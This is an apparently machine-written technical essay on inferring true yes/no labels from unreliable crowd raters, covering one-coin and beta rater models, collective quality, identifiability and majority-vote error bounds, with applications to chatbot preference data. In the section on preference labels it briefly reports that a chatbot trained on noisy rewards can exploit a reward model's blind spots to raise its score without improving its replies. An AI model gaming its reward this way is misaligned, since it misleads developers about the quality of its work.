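# Learning true binary labels from anonymous, unreliable human raters

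## Binary labels, unreliable raters and two meanings of the right answer

Much of the data used in machine learning consists of yes/no judgments by people whose skill nobody has measured. Recovering the correct answers from such judgments is a long-standing problem in statistics. Several people answer each question, some of them carelessly or badly, and the researcher has only their answers and no answer key. Dawid and Skene posed a version of the problem in 1979, for patients whom several clinicians had classified. It became a practical concern in computer science with crowdsourcing, in which a company or laboratory gives small tasks to large numbers of strangers online. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ImageNet, an image collection with about 14 million labels from roughly 25,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

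Chatbot developers now pay for similar judgments. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to rate and critique sets of ChatGPT replies to real prompts. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs crowd workers do to improve its models.

In a typical job, a rater compares two chatbot replies to a question, such as whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One reply lists factors to consider and runs to 356 words, while the other treats the choice as a matter of personal preference and takes 53. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to illustrate disagreement over length. It comes from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 such comparisons, each judged by four people. Suppose that three strangers compare the two replies, and that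 two prefer the short one and the third prefers the long one.

The question is a task, each stranger is a rater, and each answer is a label. Researchers usually code the two possible labels as +1 and -1. If +1 means the short reply is better, the three labels are +1, +1 and -1. Their sum is +1, and the sign of the sum is the majority vote. An odd number of raters rules out ties. Majority voting is appealing largely because it needs no information about the raters, and it is the usual way to merge several people's labels before training a model on them.

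### What preference labels are for

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two replies and a label for the better reply. Developers collect these pairs because people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the two-stage method, developers first fit a reward model, often a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single score, r. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate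 reward model and fits the language model itself to the pairs. Neither method, in its standard form, checks the labels for errors. If the reward model already scores the better reply 2 points higher, a correct label widens the gap with a pull of 1 − σ(2), about 0.12, while a wrong label narrows it with a pull of σ(2), about 0.88, so one wrong label cancels about seven correct ones. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), the reward model can memorise erroneous patterns, and the chatbot can then learn to exploit the reward model's blind spots, raising its score without writing better replies.

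### The one-coin model

Majority voting gives every rater the same weight, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming equal reliability. To reason about raters who differ, researchers need some account of how a rater arrives at a label. The simplest one gives each rater j a single number, the reliability p_j, which is the probability that a label from that rater is correct. Write t_i for the true label of task i, which is +1 or -1 and which nobody observes. The label that rater j gives to task i is then

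A_ij = t_i with probability p_j, and A_ij = −t_i with probability 1 − p_j.

A rater with p = 1 is always right, a rater with p = 1/2 is right half the time, as if guessing at random, and a rater with p = 0 is always wrong. Karger, Oh and Shah (2013) build their theory on this model in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) explains the model's usual name, the one-coin model, by describing a rater who tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to give the right label, and who uses the same coin whatever the true label is.

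Using the same coin for every task is already a restriction. Dawid and Skene gave each rater a full table of error rates, which for yes/no tasks reduces to two coins, one for tasks whose true label is +1 and another for tasks whose true label is -1. Some raters need both coins. If +1 means "the reply shown first is better", then a rater who tends to pick the first reply will do well on the +1 tasks and badly on the -1 tasks, which a single p can't describe.

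The one-coin model also assumes that all tasks are equally difficult, so each rater has the same chance of being right on every task. *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (2023) relaxes this by allowing each rater one accuracy on easy tasks and another on hard tasks, with the crowd's labels more informative overall on the easy ones.

Finally, the model assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, so one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This independence is largely why extra raters are worth paying for. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If they all make mistakes on the same tasks, the majority vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single rater.

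The assumptions about difficulty and independence tend to fail together. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into the difficulty of the item, stable differences between raters, and momentary slips by a tired or distracted rater. One example of a difficult item is "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. A sentence like that can mislead many raters at once, so their errors will seem correlated to anyone who ignores difficulty. Chew and colleagues applied their framework to a dataset of judgments about how one sentence bears on another, and found evidence for all three sources of error. The one-coin model can account for stable differences and slips, but not for difficulty.

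Researchers knowingly keep using this simple model despite its limitations. *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (2019) defends the choice by arguing that the model shows the basic properties of crowdsourcing without the complications of richer models. That seems a fair reason to prove theorems about it, but it is a weaker reason to expect any particular crowd to behave as the theorems predict.

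### Three degrees of anonymity

Knowing which raters are reliable can matter more than having many of them. Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time and two others answer by tossing coins. The majority of the three is right only 72.5% of the time, so it would be far better to use the good rater's labels alone if we knew which rater that was. Whether we can find out depends on what the records contain, and "anonymous" can mean three quite different things about them.

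**Recognisable raters.** Even without names, the organiser can tell that today's rater is the same person as last week's, and can hire that person again. On Mechanical Turk, the requester pays the worker without either knowing the other's identity, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013). Each appears to the other as a 14-character sequence, according to the version of the story on the UT iSchool site. A persistent code lets an organiser set an entrance exam, keep a record of past work and send more tasks to the people who do well. Karger and colleagues doubt that this works in an open market. The crowd is large and transient, workers choose their own tasks, and nothing stops a worker from starting over with a new account.

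**Linked labels.** The rater may be a stranger who never returns, but the researcher knows which labels came from the same person. Karger and colleagues describe their raters as "neither persistent nor identifiable", but each arriving rater completes a whole batch of tasks, and the labels are recorded by batch. Suppose one stranger labels 30 tasks and agrees with the majority of the other raters on 27, while another agrees on only 16 of 30. The first is probably more reliable, so the labels in that batch should get more weight, including on tasks where the remaining raters are split. Knowing which labels came from the same person doesn't help if each person labels only one task, because then there is nothing to compare across tasks.

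**Unlinked labels.** The data record the labels for each task but not who gave them. For the necklace question, the researcher knows that the vote was two to one but cannot find out whether the dissenter is careful or careless on other tasks. Preference data often reach training in this form. In the standard notation that Liu and colleagues set out, a dataset is a list of triples (prompt, preferred reply, rejected reply) with no index for the rater.

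How anonymous the raters are therefore depends more on the file a researcher has than on the raters themselves. A company can presumably trace every label to a contractor's account and still publish a file without those links. MultiPref and a similar dataset, HelpSteer2, were first released with only the merged label for each comparison. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual labels with the help of the datasets' creators. Public datasets still differ in whether they include rater identifiers.

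### Two meanings of the right answer

The symbol t_i stands for the correct answer, but there are two accounts of what makes an answer correct.

On one account, the right answer is a fact that holds whatever the raters think. Liu and colleagues discuss an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One reply names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. Ramaphosa held the office, so a rater who picks the Zuma reply as the more accurate one is mistaken, even if every other rater agrees. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places such tasks at the objective end of a scale, along with counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document. At the other end it places tasks that people can only do by drawing on their own background and beliefs,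 and it argues that these have no single correct label.

The other meaning of the right answer is the consensus label, the answer most of the crowd would give if every member were asked. Karger and colleagues suggest this definition. Their running example is whether an image is suitable for children, which they call a highly subjective question. Under this definition, the aim is to learn the crowd's view without paying every member to look at every image.

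Even when the right answer is defined as the consensus label of a large crowd, the majority vote of the few raters who saw the task can be wrong. Suppose 60% of the crowd would prefer the short necklace reply, so the consensus label is +1. Three raters drawn at random will still return a majority for the long reply about 35% of the time (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6).

A rater's reliability p measures accuracy if the right answer is a fact, and how often the rater sides with most other people if it is the consensus. A physician among laypeople could therefore score high on accuracy and low on agreement. Karger and colleagues assume that the average reliability in the crowd is above one half. This holds automatically under the consensus definition, because more than half of the crowd sides with the consensus label on every task, so a rater drawn at random is more likely than not to be "correct".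 If the right answer is a fact, the assumption could be false for a given crowd.

Some researchers would say that the two accounts are harder to separate than this. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every reference dataset through a series of choices. One example is a widely used set of mushroom descriptions labelled "edible" or "poisonous". Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and did not record which ones those were. This is a good reason to distrust an answer key, but whether a mushroom is safe to eat still doesn't depend on its label. The argument is stronger against the consensus definition, because a consensus always depends on who was asked. Högberg and colleagues cite the team that trained an early OpenAI model on the preferences of 40 contractors and warned that the 40 were clearly not representative of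 the people who would use it. Another 40 might well have produced different "correct" labels in some cases.

Each rater may also have their own right answer. Chew and colleagues build a version of their framework that replaces the single global truth with individual truths, and they offer a test of which version better suits a given task. Preference pairs are an obvious candidate for individual truths. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which raters disagreed and concluded that more than 75% of the disagreements were influenced by things like length, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and that most came from personal preference rather than error. Such pairs still have a consensus label, and a one-coin model that targets it will treat the stranger's preference for the longer necklace reply as a mistake.

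## The spammer-hammer model, the beta model and collective quality

The one-coin model gives each rater a reliability p. A researcher who posts tasks online doesn't choose who answers them, so planning depends on the mix of reliabilities in the crowd. Karger and colleagues therefore treat each arriving rater's p as a random draw from a fixed distribution. They think it is realistic to assume that such a distribution exists, since a researcher can make this true by uploading the batches of tasks in random order, but unrealistic to assume that anyone knows what it is. Liu, Peng and Ihler, in *Variational Inference for Crowdsourcing*, give two typical choices, the spammer-hammer model and the beta model.

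### Two models of a crowd

In the spammer-hammer model, each rater is a hammer (p = 1) with probability q and otherwise a spammer (p = 1/2). Hammers always label correctly, while spammers click at random to collect the fee. If q = 0.3, a rater picked at random is right 65% of the time (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/2).

A real crowd probably does contain people in between, and the beta model allows for them. It spreads reliabilities over the whole range from 0 to 1 with density

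f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where α and β are positive numbers and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean reliability is α/(α + β), and raising α and β in proportion makes the raters more alike. In a Beta(6, 2) crowd, for example, the mean is 75%, and about 69% of raters have a reliability between 60% and 90%.

Liu, Peng and Ihler point out that as α and β shrink towards zero together, the beta model approaches a crowd in which half the raters are always right and half are always wrong. Very large values produce raters who are practically identical. They use Beta(2, 1), which makes high reliabilities more common than low ones. It performed well in their experiments even when the crowd's true distribution was quite different.

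Every beta crowd contains some raters who are worse than chance (about 6% for Beta(6, 2)), whereas a spammer-hammer crowd contains none. Researchers often call such raters adversaries, but a rater can have a p close to 0 without meaning any harm, for example by misreading the instructions and picking the worse reply each time.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use both distributions to model chatbot users who choose between two replies to their own prompts. Each user has an attentiveness η between 0 and 1. If a share s of the population would prefer reply A, the user picks A with probability 1/2 + η(s − 1/2). They let η either take one value for casual users and another for attentive users, or follow a beta distribution in which most users are moderately attentive.

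A user with η = 0 picks a reply at random, like a spammer, but a user with η = 1 is not necessarily a hammer. If 60% of people prefer reply A, even a fully attentive user picks it only 60% of the time. A user with η = 0.2 would also pick reply A 60% of the time if everyone in the population preferred it. Cai and Li acknowledge that the labels alone cannot distinguish these two cases, so they generate the two replies with different models and assume that they know how often people prefer one model's replies to the other's. They suggest estimating this rate from a few tens of pairs labelled by engineers or language experts.

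### Other meanings of "spammer"

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer more broadly as anyone whose labels do not depend on the true label. The spammer may toss a coin with any bias, so a rater who always picks the first reply also counts.

Raykar and Yu define a spammer using the two-coin model, in which a rater is right with probability a when the true label is +1 and with probability b when it is -1. The rater therefore answers +1 with probability a on the +1 tasks and 1 − b on the -1 tasks. If these probabilities are equal, so that a + b = 1, the answer is independent of the true label and the rater is a spammer. Raykar and Yu score each rater by (a + b − 1)², which is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect rater. A rater who always picks the first reply has a = 1 and b = 0, and so scores 0.

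This differs from measuring accuracy. If the first reply is the better one in 90% of pairs, a rater who always picks the first reply is 90% accurate, and a researcher using the one-coin model would consider that rater very good. Shuffling the order of the replies lowers the accuracy to 50%. Even then, two raters who always pick the first reply will agree on every task, while two who choose by tossing a coin will agree on about half.

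Raykar and Yu mention that some people also call biased or malicious raters spammers, and Ba (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, sorts spammers into three categories by behaviour. Karger and colleagues note that their use of the term differs from Raykar and Yu's. They need only the narrow sense of a rater with p = 1/2.

### Mean advantage and collective quality

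When a = b = p, Raykar and Yu's score becomes (2p − 1)². The quantity inside the brackets, 2p − 1, is the rater's advantage over guessing. It is 1 for a hammer, 0 for a spammer and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two averages over the crowd summarise it:

μ = E[2p − 1] and q = E[(2p − 1)²],

where E means the average over raters. μ is the mean advantage and q is the collective quality, or "average quality" in the earlier conference paper by Karger, Oh and Shah, *Iterative Learning for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*.

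In the spammer-hammer model, each hammer contributes 1 to the average of the squares and each spammer contributes 0. Collective quality therefore equals the share of hammers, which is why q stands for both. The two are equal only if the hammers are perfect. *Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation* (Ok, Oh and colleagues, 2016) simulates a crowd in which half the raters are spammers and half are hammers with p = 0.9. Its collective quality is 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32, which is lower than the share of hammers, 0.5.

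For the beta model, the first step is to expand the square:

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), so q = 1 − 4E[p(1 − p)].

Multiplying the beta density by p(1 − p) raises each of its two exponents by one, so the average of p(1 − p) is B(α+1, β+1)/B(α, β). The constant B(α, β) equals Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α+β), where Γ is a continuous version of the factorial with the property Γ(x+1) = xΓ(x). Adding one to both α and β therefore multiplies the top of that fraction by αβ and the bottom by (α+β)(α+β+1). This gives

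E[p(1 − p)] = αβ/((α+β)(α+β+1)), and hence q = 1 − 4αβ/((α+β)(α+β+1)).

The mean advantage is easier to find. Since the mean of p is α/(α+β), μ = (α − β)/(α + β).

### Why the advantage is squared

Squaring removes the sign, so a rater who is always wrong counts as much as one who is always right. If we know that a rater is always wrong, and that rater prefers the short necklace reply, we can be sure that the long one is better.

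The same holds for less extreme raters. By Bayes' rule, a label of +1 from a rater with reliability p adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds that the true label is +1. This is about +2.2 if p = 0.9 and −2.2 if p = 0.1, so the two labels are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. If p = 1/2, the label adds zero and can be ignored.

Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, illustrated this with 30 simulated raters who labelled 500 tasks. Ten raters were good, ten were spammers and ten were malicious, meaning they tended to give the wrong label. When Raykar and Yu ranked the raters by estimated score, the spammers took the last ten places, and the malicious raters were mixed in with the good ones above them. A ranking by accuracy would have put the malicious raters at the bottom.

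The absolute value of 2p − 1 would also treat the always-right and the always-wrong alike. The reason for preferring the square has to do with weighted voting. Suppose ℓ raters label a task, and we know each rater's advantage and use it as the weight of that rater's vote. A label coded as +1 or -1 equals, on average, the true label times the rater's advantage. Once we weight it by the advantage again, its average contribution is the true label times (2p − 1)². The weighted sum therefore leans towards the truth by ℓq on average, and its variance is ℓ(q − q²). An unweighted sum, which is what majority voting uses, leans by ℓμ with variance ℓ(1 − μ²). Dividing the squared lean by the variance gives a signal-to-noise ratio for each:

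weighted vote: ℓq/(1 − q); majority vote: ℓμ²/(1 − μ²).

So q plays the same role for a weighted vote as μ² does for a majority vote. In practice the researcher doesn't know the weights, but Karger and colleagues prove error bounds in terms of q for a method that estimates the weights from linked labels.

### Three crowds with the same accuracy

The difference between μ and q is easiest to see by comparing crowds with the same mean accuracy. In each of the three crowds below, a randomly chosen rater is right 75% of the time, so μ = 0.5.

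| Crowd | μ | Variance of p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is right 75% of the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Beta(6, 2) | 0.5 | 1/48 | 1/3 |
| Half hammers, half spammers | 0.5 | 1/16 | 0.5 |

For the beta crowd, the formula gives q = 1 − 48/72 = 1/3. The pattern across the table follows from the fact that the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which here means

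q = μ² + 4 Var(p).

With mean accuracy fixed, collective quality rises as the raters become more unequal. "Quality" is perhaps a misleading word, because the third crowd's labels are no more accurate than the first's. If three random raters label a task, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time in all three crowds. The crowds differ in how much can be gained from knowing how reliable each rater is. In the crowd of identical raters, this knowledge doesn't help. In the half-and-half crowd, someone who could recognise the hammers would be wrong only if all three raters were spammers (a chance of 1/8) and the resulting guess was also wrong, so they would be right about 94% of the time.

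Crowds with the same q can also have different mean accuracies. Karger and colleagues estimated q at about 0.175 for 28 Mechanical Turk workers who compared colours. A crowd of 17.5% hammers and 82.5% spammers would have that q and a mean accuracy of about 59%. A crowd in which everyone was right 71% of the time would have the same q.

Because q is an average over raters, it is easy to calculate for a mixture of crowds. If 40% of the raters come from a crowd with q = 0.5 and 60% from one with q = 0.25, the mixture has q = 0.35. Karger and colleagues conclude that a researcher should hire only from the crowd with the highest q per unit of price, because the number of labels their method needs per task grows in proportion to 1/q. A crowd with q = 0.5 that charges 6 cents a label is a worse buy than one with q = 0.25 that charges 2 cents.

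Karger and colleagues also note that an entrance test can raise q by changing who takes part. Suppose a spammer-hammer crowd has q = 0.3 and the test has five yes/no questions with known answers. Every hammer passes, but only one spammer in 32 does, so q among those who pass is about 0.93. This assumes people work as hard after the test as during it, which Karger and colleagues say nobody can guarantee.

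### How μ limits q

A variance can't be negative, so μ² ≤ q in any crowd, with equality only if all the raters are equally reliable. If nobody is worse than chance, every advantage lies between 0 and 1, and squaring it can't make it larger. So q ≤ μ, with equality only if every rater is a perfect hammer or a spammer. The first and last crowds in the table are therefore the two extremes of q for μ = 0.5 when nobody is worse than chance.

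Karger and colleagues leave that condition out of both the conference paper and the longer 2013 version, where they state that q ≤ μ ≤ √q "by definition". The second inequality always holds when μ is positive, but the first can fail. It fails for a crowd simulated by Ok and colleagues, in which a quarter of the raters had p = 0.1, a quarter had p = 0.5 and half had p = 0.9, giving μ = 0.2 and q = 0.48.

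A few bad raters need not break the inequality, however. Subtracting the two beta formulas gives

μ − q = 2β(α − β − 1)/((α+β)(α+β+1)),

so in a beta crowd q ≤ μ exactly when α is at least β + 1. Beta(6, 2) meets this condition comfortably. Beta(2, 1) only just does. Its μ and q are both 1/3, even though a quarter of its raters are worse than chance.

The omission does not seem to affect the main theorem of Karger and colleagues, which assumes only that μ is positive and that there are enough labels. It does affect their remarks about the number of rounds their method needs, which grows with log(q/μ²). They say the worst case is μ = q, but with enough adversaries μ can be much smaller than q, and the method will then need more rounds.

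### Why μ must be positive

Now suppose every rater is always wrong. Then q = 1, the highest possible value, and μ = −1. The crowd votes unanimously for the wrong label on every task, so its data look exactly like those from a crowd of hammers working on tasks with the opposite true labels.

The same problem arises with any set of true labels and reliabilities. If we reverse every true label and replace each p with 1 − p, a rater who gave +1 to a certain task with probability 0.8 still does so with probability 0.8. All the raters' labels keep the same probabilities, so we can't tell the two situations apart however much data we collect. Knowing q doesn't help either, because q depends on the square of 2p − 1, and replacing p with 1 − p only changes the sign of 2p − 1. Assuming that μ > 0 selects the version in which raters are, on average, right more often than wrong. Karger and colleagues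 add that if we knew μ to be negative, we could run the same method and reverse all its answers.

If μ is exactly zero, even that does not help. If half the crowd is always right and the other half always wrong, q is again 1, and the raters form two camps that contradict each other on every task. A researcher with linked labels could soon sort everyone into the correct camp, but would have no reason to believe one camp over the other. Liu, Peng and Ihler make the same point in Bayesian terms. If the distribution of reliabilities is symmetric around 1/2, the probability that a task's true label is +1 stays at 50% whatever the raters answer.

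Ok and colleagues regard μ > 0 as a harmless assumption because they take the right answer to be the consensus label, which automatically makes μ positive. If the right answer is a fact independent of the consensus, the raters' labels alone cannot show whether μ is positive, though a few tasks with known answers could.

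## Proofs about unlinked labels: what majority voting recovers

Suppose that several people label each task and that every label comes from a new rater, whom the researcher never meets again. Each label then involves two steps of chance. The crowd supplies a random rater, and that rater is right with probability p. Averaged over the crowd, the chance that the label is correct is

E[p] = (1 + μ)/2.

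Given the true label, labels on the same task are independent because each comes from a separate draw, and no two tasks share a rater. The probability of any set of labels therefore depends on the crowd only through μ. All three crowds in the table above have μ = 0.5, so each label has a 75% chance of being right, and the labels have the same distribution for all three. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether half the raters were guessing.

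Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) prove a more general version of this in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. They consider a large number of coins, each with its own unknown probability p of heads and each flipped t times, and show that the results depend only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^t across the coins. One flip per coin reveals only the average p. Two flips per coin also reveal how much p varies. For example, if HH, HT, TH and TT are equally common, almost every coin must be close to fair, because a mixture of biased coins would produce more matching pairs. A rater who labels one task is like a coin flipped once, but the researcher has even less information than someone flipping coins, because they can't see which labels are correct.

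The argument needs a crowd large enough that the same people rarely label several tasks together. If the same five people label everything, differences in their accuracy affect the votes even when the labels are anonymous. For example, three hammers and two spammers have the same average accuracy as five people who are each right 80% of the time, but the first group will be unanimous on 25% of tasks and the second on about 33%.

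### What agreement reveals

Two raters who label the same task agree if both are right or both are wrong. With fresh raters, the probability of this is

((1 + μ)/2)² + ((1 − μ)/2)² = (1 + μ²)/2.

A researcher can measure the agreement rate without knowing any true labels, and then solve for μ². In the three crowds with μ = 0.5, raters agree 62.5% of the time, so μ² = 2 × 0.625 − 1 = 0.25. That makes μ either 0.5 or −0.5, and since μ is assumed to be positive, it must be 0.5. With two labels on each of 10,000 tasks, the estimate of μ would usually be within 0.02 of the true value.

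This requires at least two labels per task. If only one person judged each preference pair, there is no agreement to measure, and the labels alone give no information about μ.

Two labels per task are enough only under the one-coin model. Suppose half the tasks in one job have the true label +1, and raters are right 70% of the time on both kinds of task. In a second job, 80% of the tasks have the true label +1, and raters are right on 60% of the +1 tasks and 90% of the −1 tasks. In both jobs, two raters both answer +1 on 29% of tasks, both answer −1 on 29% and split on 42%. Pairs of labels therefore can't distinguish the jobs, even though average accuracy is 70% in the first and 66% in the second. A third label can, because three raters all answer +1 on 18.5% of tasks in the first job and 17.3% in the second.

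Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, show that yes/no tasks need at least three labels per item when error rates may differ between the classes, and that tasks with C possible answers need 2C − 1. Even then, the data do not determine which class is which, much as they do not determine the sign of μ. To avoid paying for more labels, Nguyen and colleagues generate extra ones from the labels of similar items. This assumes that people label similar items similarly, which seems reasonable for photographs of animals but less so for pairs of chatbot replies, where a small factual error can reverse the right answer.

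To find q, we can write agreement as the product of two labels on a task. The labels are +1 and −1, so the product is +1 if the raters agree and −1 if they don't. Its average is μ × μ = μ², because the true label appears twice in the product and its square is always 1.

Now let the same two raters, j and k, label two tasks, and multiply all four labels together. Both true labels again square to 1. Each rater appears twice, so for given reliabilities the expected product is

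(2p_j − 1)² (2p_k − 1)².

Averaged over the crowd, this is q × q = q². Since q cannot be negative, the square root gives q.

If four different people had given the four labels, each would contribute 2p − 1 only once, and the average would be μ⁴. In the half-hammer crowd, q² is 0.25 and μ⁴ is 0.0625. So two people from that crowd who label the same two tasks will agree on both or disagree on both 62.5% of the time. If a new pair labels the second task, this happens 53.1% of the time.

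Estimating q therefore requires linked labels. Unlinked labels from a large crowd can only narrow q to a range, which is 0.25 to 0.5 if μ = 0.5 and nobody is worse than chance. Linked labels can also show which individuals are reliable. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) estimates each rater's reliability from the correlations within groups of three raters, again without any true labels.

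Differences between tasks do show up in unlinked labels, and they can distort the estimate of μ. Suppose everyone is right on half the tasks and guesses on the other half. Raters then agree 75% of the time, so the formula would estimate their accuracy at about 85%, when it is actually 75%. With five labels per task, a researcher could notice that unanimous votes were more common than they would be if the crowd were equally accurate on every task.

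### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest result about majority voting in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the modern statement, which assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same probability, greater than 1/2, of being right. Among groups with an odd number of voters, the majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

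Let a be the probability that one voter is right. Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote. In that case, the new voters correct a wrong majority if both are right, and overturn a right majority if both are wrong. The probabilities of these two events are in the ratio (1 − a)a² to a(1 − a)², which simplifies to a to 1 − a. If a is above 1/2, corrections are more likely, so the majority's probability of being right rises as the group grows. It approaches 1 by the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes converges to a, which is more than half.

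Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are equally competent, but it also applies to a crowd of hammers and spammers as long as μ is positive. A fresh rater from any crowd is right with probability (1 + μ)/2, however much the raters differ in competence.

Independence is harder to secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that even people who never communicate share evidence, language and habits of thought, so they tend to make the same mistakes. We could try to restore independence by considering each task separately and holding fixed everything the raters share. But on some tasks the shared evidence is misleading, and most people will be wrong. The entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, because circumstances that make one assumption plausible usually make the other implausible.

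This tension disappears if the right answer is the consensus label. When the researcher picks raters at random from a large crowd, their votes on a given task are independent draws from the answers its members would give, whatever led them to those answers. More than half of those answers match the consensus label by definition, so the majority vote approaches that label as raters are added, on every task, including those that mislead most people. If the right answer is a fact, the majority vote approaches the wrong answer on those tasks. For example, if 60% of a crowd believed that Jacob Zuma was still president of South Africa, the majority vote of 1,001 randomly chosen members would almost certainly be wrong.

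Agreement between raters doesn't help to identify such tasks. The agreement rate is 68% whether 80% of the crowd is right or 80% is wrong. Unlinked labels can therefore show the size of the majority on a task, but not whether the majority is right.

Reaching the consensus can also take many labels when opinion is close. In the earlier example, 60% of the crowd preferred the short necklace reply, and the majority vote of three random raters differed from the consensus about 35% of the time. Lowering this error rate to 5% takes about 65 raters.

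### How fast the error falls

Condorcet's theorem gives the limit but not the speed. For that, code each correct label as +1 and each wrong one as −1, and let S be the sum of the ℓ codes for a task. Majority voting can fail only if S is zero or negative. For any positive number λ, this is the same as e^(−λS) being at least 1, and the probability that a positive quantity is at least 1 can't exceed its average. Since the labels are independent, the average of e^(−λS) is a product of ℓ equal factors. A standard inequality says that each factor is at most e^(−λμ + λ²/2). Choosing λ = μ makes this as small as possible, and gives

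P(majority vote is wrong) ≤ exp(−ℓμ²/2).

Ok and colleagues use this bound. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) contains a version with an extra factor of 2, derived from Hoeffding's inequality.

The bound is loose when there are only a few labels. With μ = 0.5 and five labels, it gives a maximum error of 54%, while the true error is about 10%. By the bound, 37 labels are needed to guarantee an error below 1%, although 19 are enough. The bound is more useful for showing how the number of labels must grow as μ shrinks, since halving μ multiplies the number by four.

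A similar bound holds for a fixed group of raters. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, prove that if everyone in the group labels every task, the error of majority voting is at most exp(−ℓμ²/2), where μ is now the group's average advantage. They also prove that if the average reliability stays below 1/2 as the group grows, the share of wrong answers approaches 100%.

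### When no other rule does better

A researcher with unlinked labels might still hope for a better rule than counting votes. Under the one-coin model there isn't one, provided that both true labels are equally likely. If k of the ℓ labels on a task are +1, the odds that the true label is +1 are

((1 + μ)/(1 − μ))^(2k − ℓ) to 1.

The exponent is the margin of the vote. With μ = 0.5, a vote of three to two gives odds of 3 to 1 for the majority's answer, and a vote of four to one gives 27 to 1. The odds favour the majority's answer at any margin as long as μ is positive, so the researcher doesn't need to know its exact value. Ok and colleagues also conclude that majority voting is optimal when each rater labels a single task (r = 1), where "there is nothing to learn about the workers".

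"Optimal" here means that no method can do better with the same labels. An oracle that knew each rater's reliability could still do better.

Majority voting may no longer be the best rule when one answer is much more common than the other. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) study an odd number of raters who all have the same error rate ϱ, below 1/2. They compare majority voting with the best rule for someone who knows both ϱ and the share of tasks in each class. The two rules give the same answers if and only if the share of tasks with a given true label lies between ϱ and 1 − ϱ. They credit Nitzan and Paroush (1981) with the case of balanced classes. The result also applies to unlinked labels, because fresh raters from a mixed crowd behave like raters with a common error rate of (1 − μ)/2.

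If each rater is wrong with probability ϱ, a one-vote majority, the weakest possible, gives odds of (1 − ϱ)/ϱ for its label, so only stronger prior odds should override it. If raters are right 75% of the time and 90% of tasks have the true label +1, the prior odds of 9 to 1 outweigh the 3 to 1 odds from a one-vote majority for −1, and +1 is still the better guess. Four votes to one for −1 would be enough to change the guess. For preference pairs, the developer can easily remove the imbalance by shuffling the order of the two replies, so that "the first reply is better" is true half the time.

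Shuffling does not help if raters' error rates on +1 and −1 tasks differ for some other reason. Purificato and colleagues extend their condition to that case, where majority voting can fail even with balanced classes. For example, raters who are right on 60% of the +1 tasks and 90% of the −1 tasks seldom answer +1 by mistake, so a +1 answer is strong evidence that the true label is +1. If two raters answer +1 and three answer −1, the odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of +1, despite the majority vote for −1.

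### The price of losing the links

In the three crowds with μ = 0.5, a majority vote of five fresh raters is right about 89.6% of the time. An oracle does no better in the crowd where everyone is right 75% of the time. In the half-hammer crowd, an oracle has to guess only when all five raters are spammers, which happens on average in one task in 32. It is therefore right about 98.4% of the time, while the majority vote makes more than six times as many errors from the same labels.

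The gap between majority voting and an oracle widens as hammers become rarer. In a spammer-hammer crowd, ℓ raters include about ℓq hammers, who all vote for the right answer. The spammers' votes mostly cancel out, but usually leave a surplus of roughly √ℓ votes on one side. The hammers reliably outvote this surplus only if ℓq is larger than √ℓ, or equivalently, if ℓ is larger than 1/q². An oracle needs just one hammer, so it needs only about 1/q raters on average.

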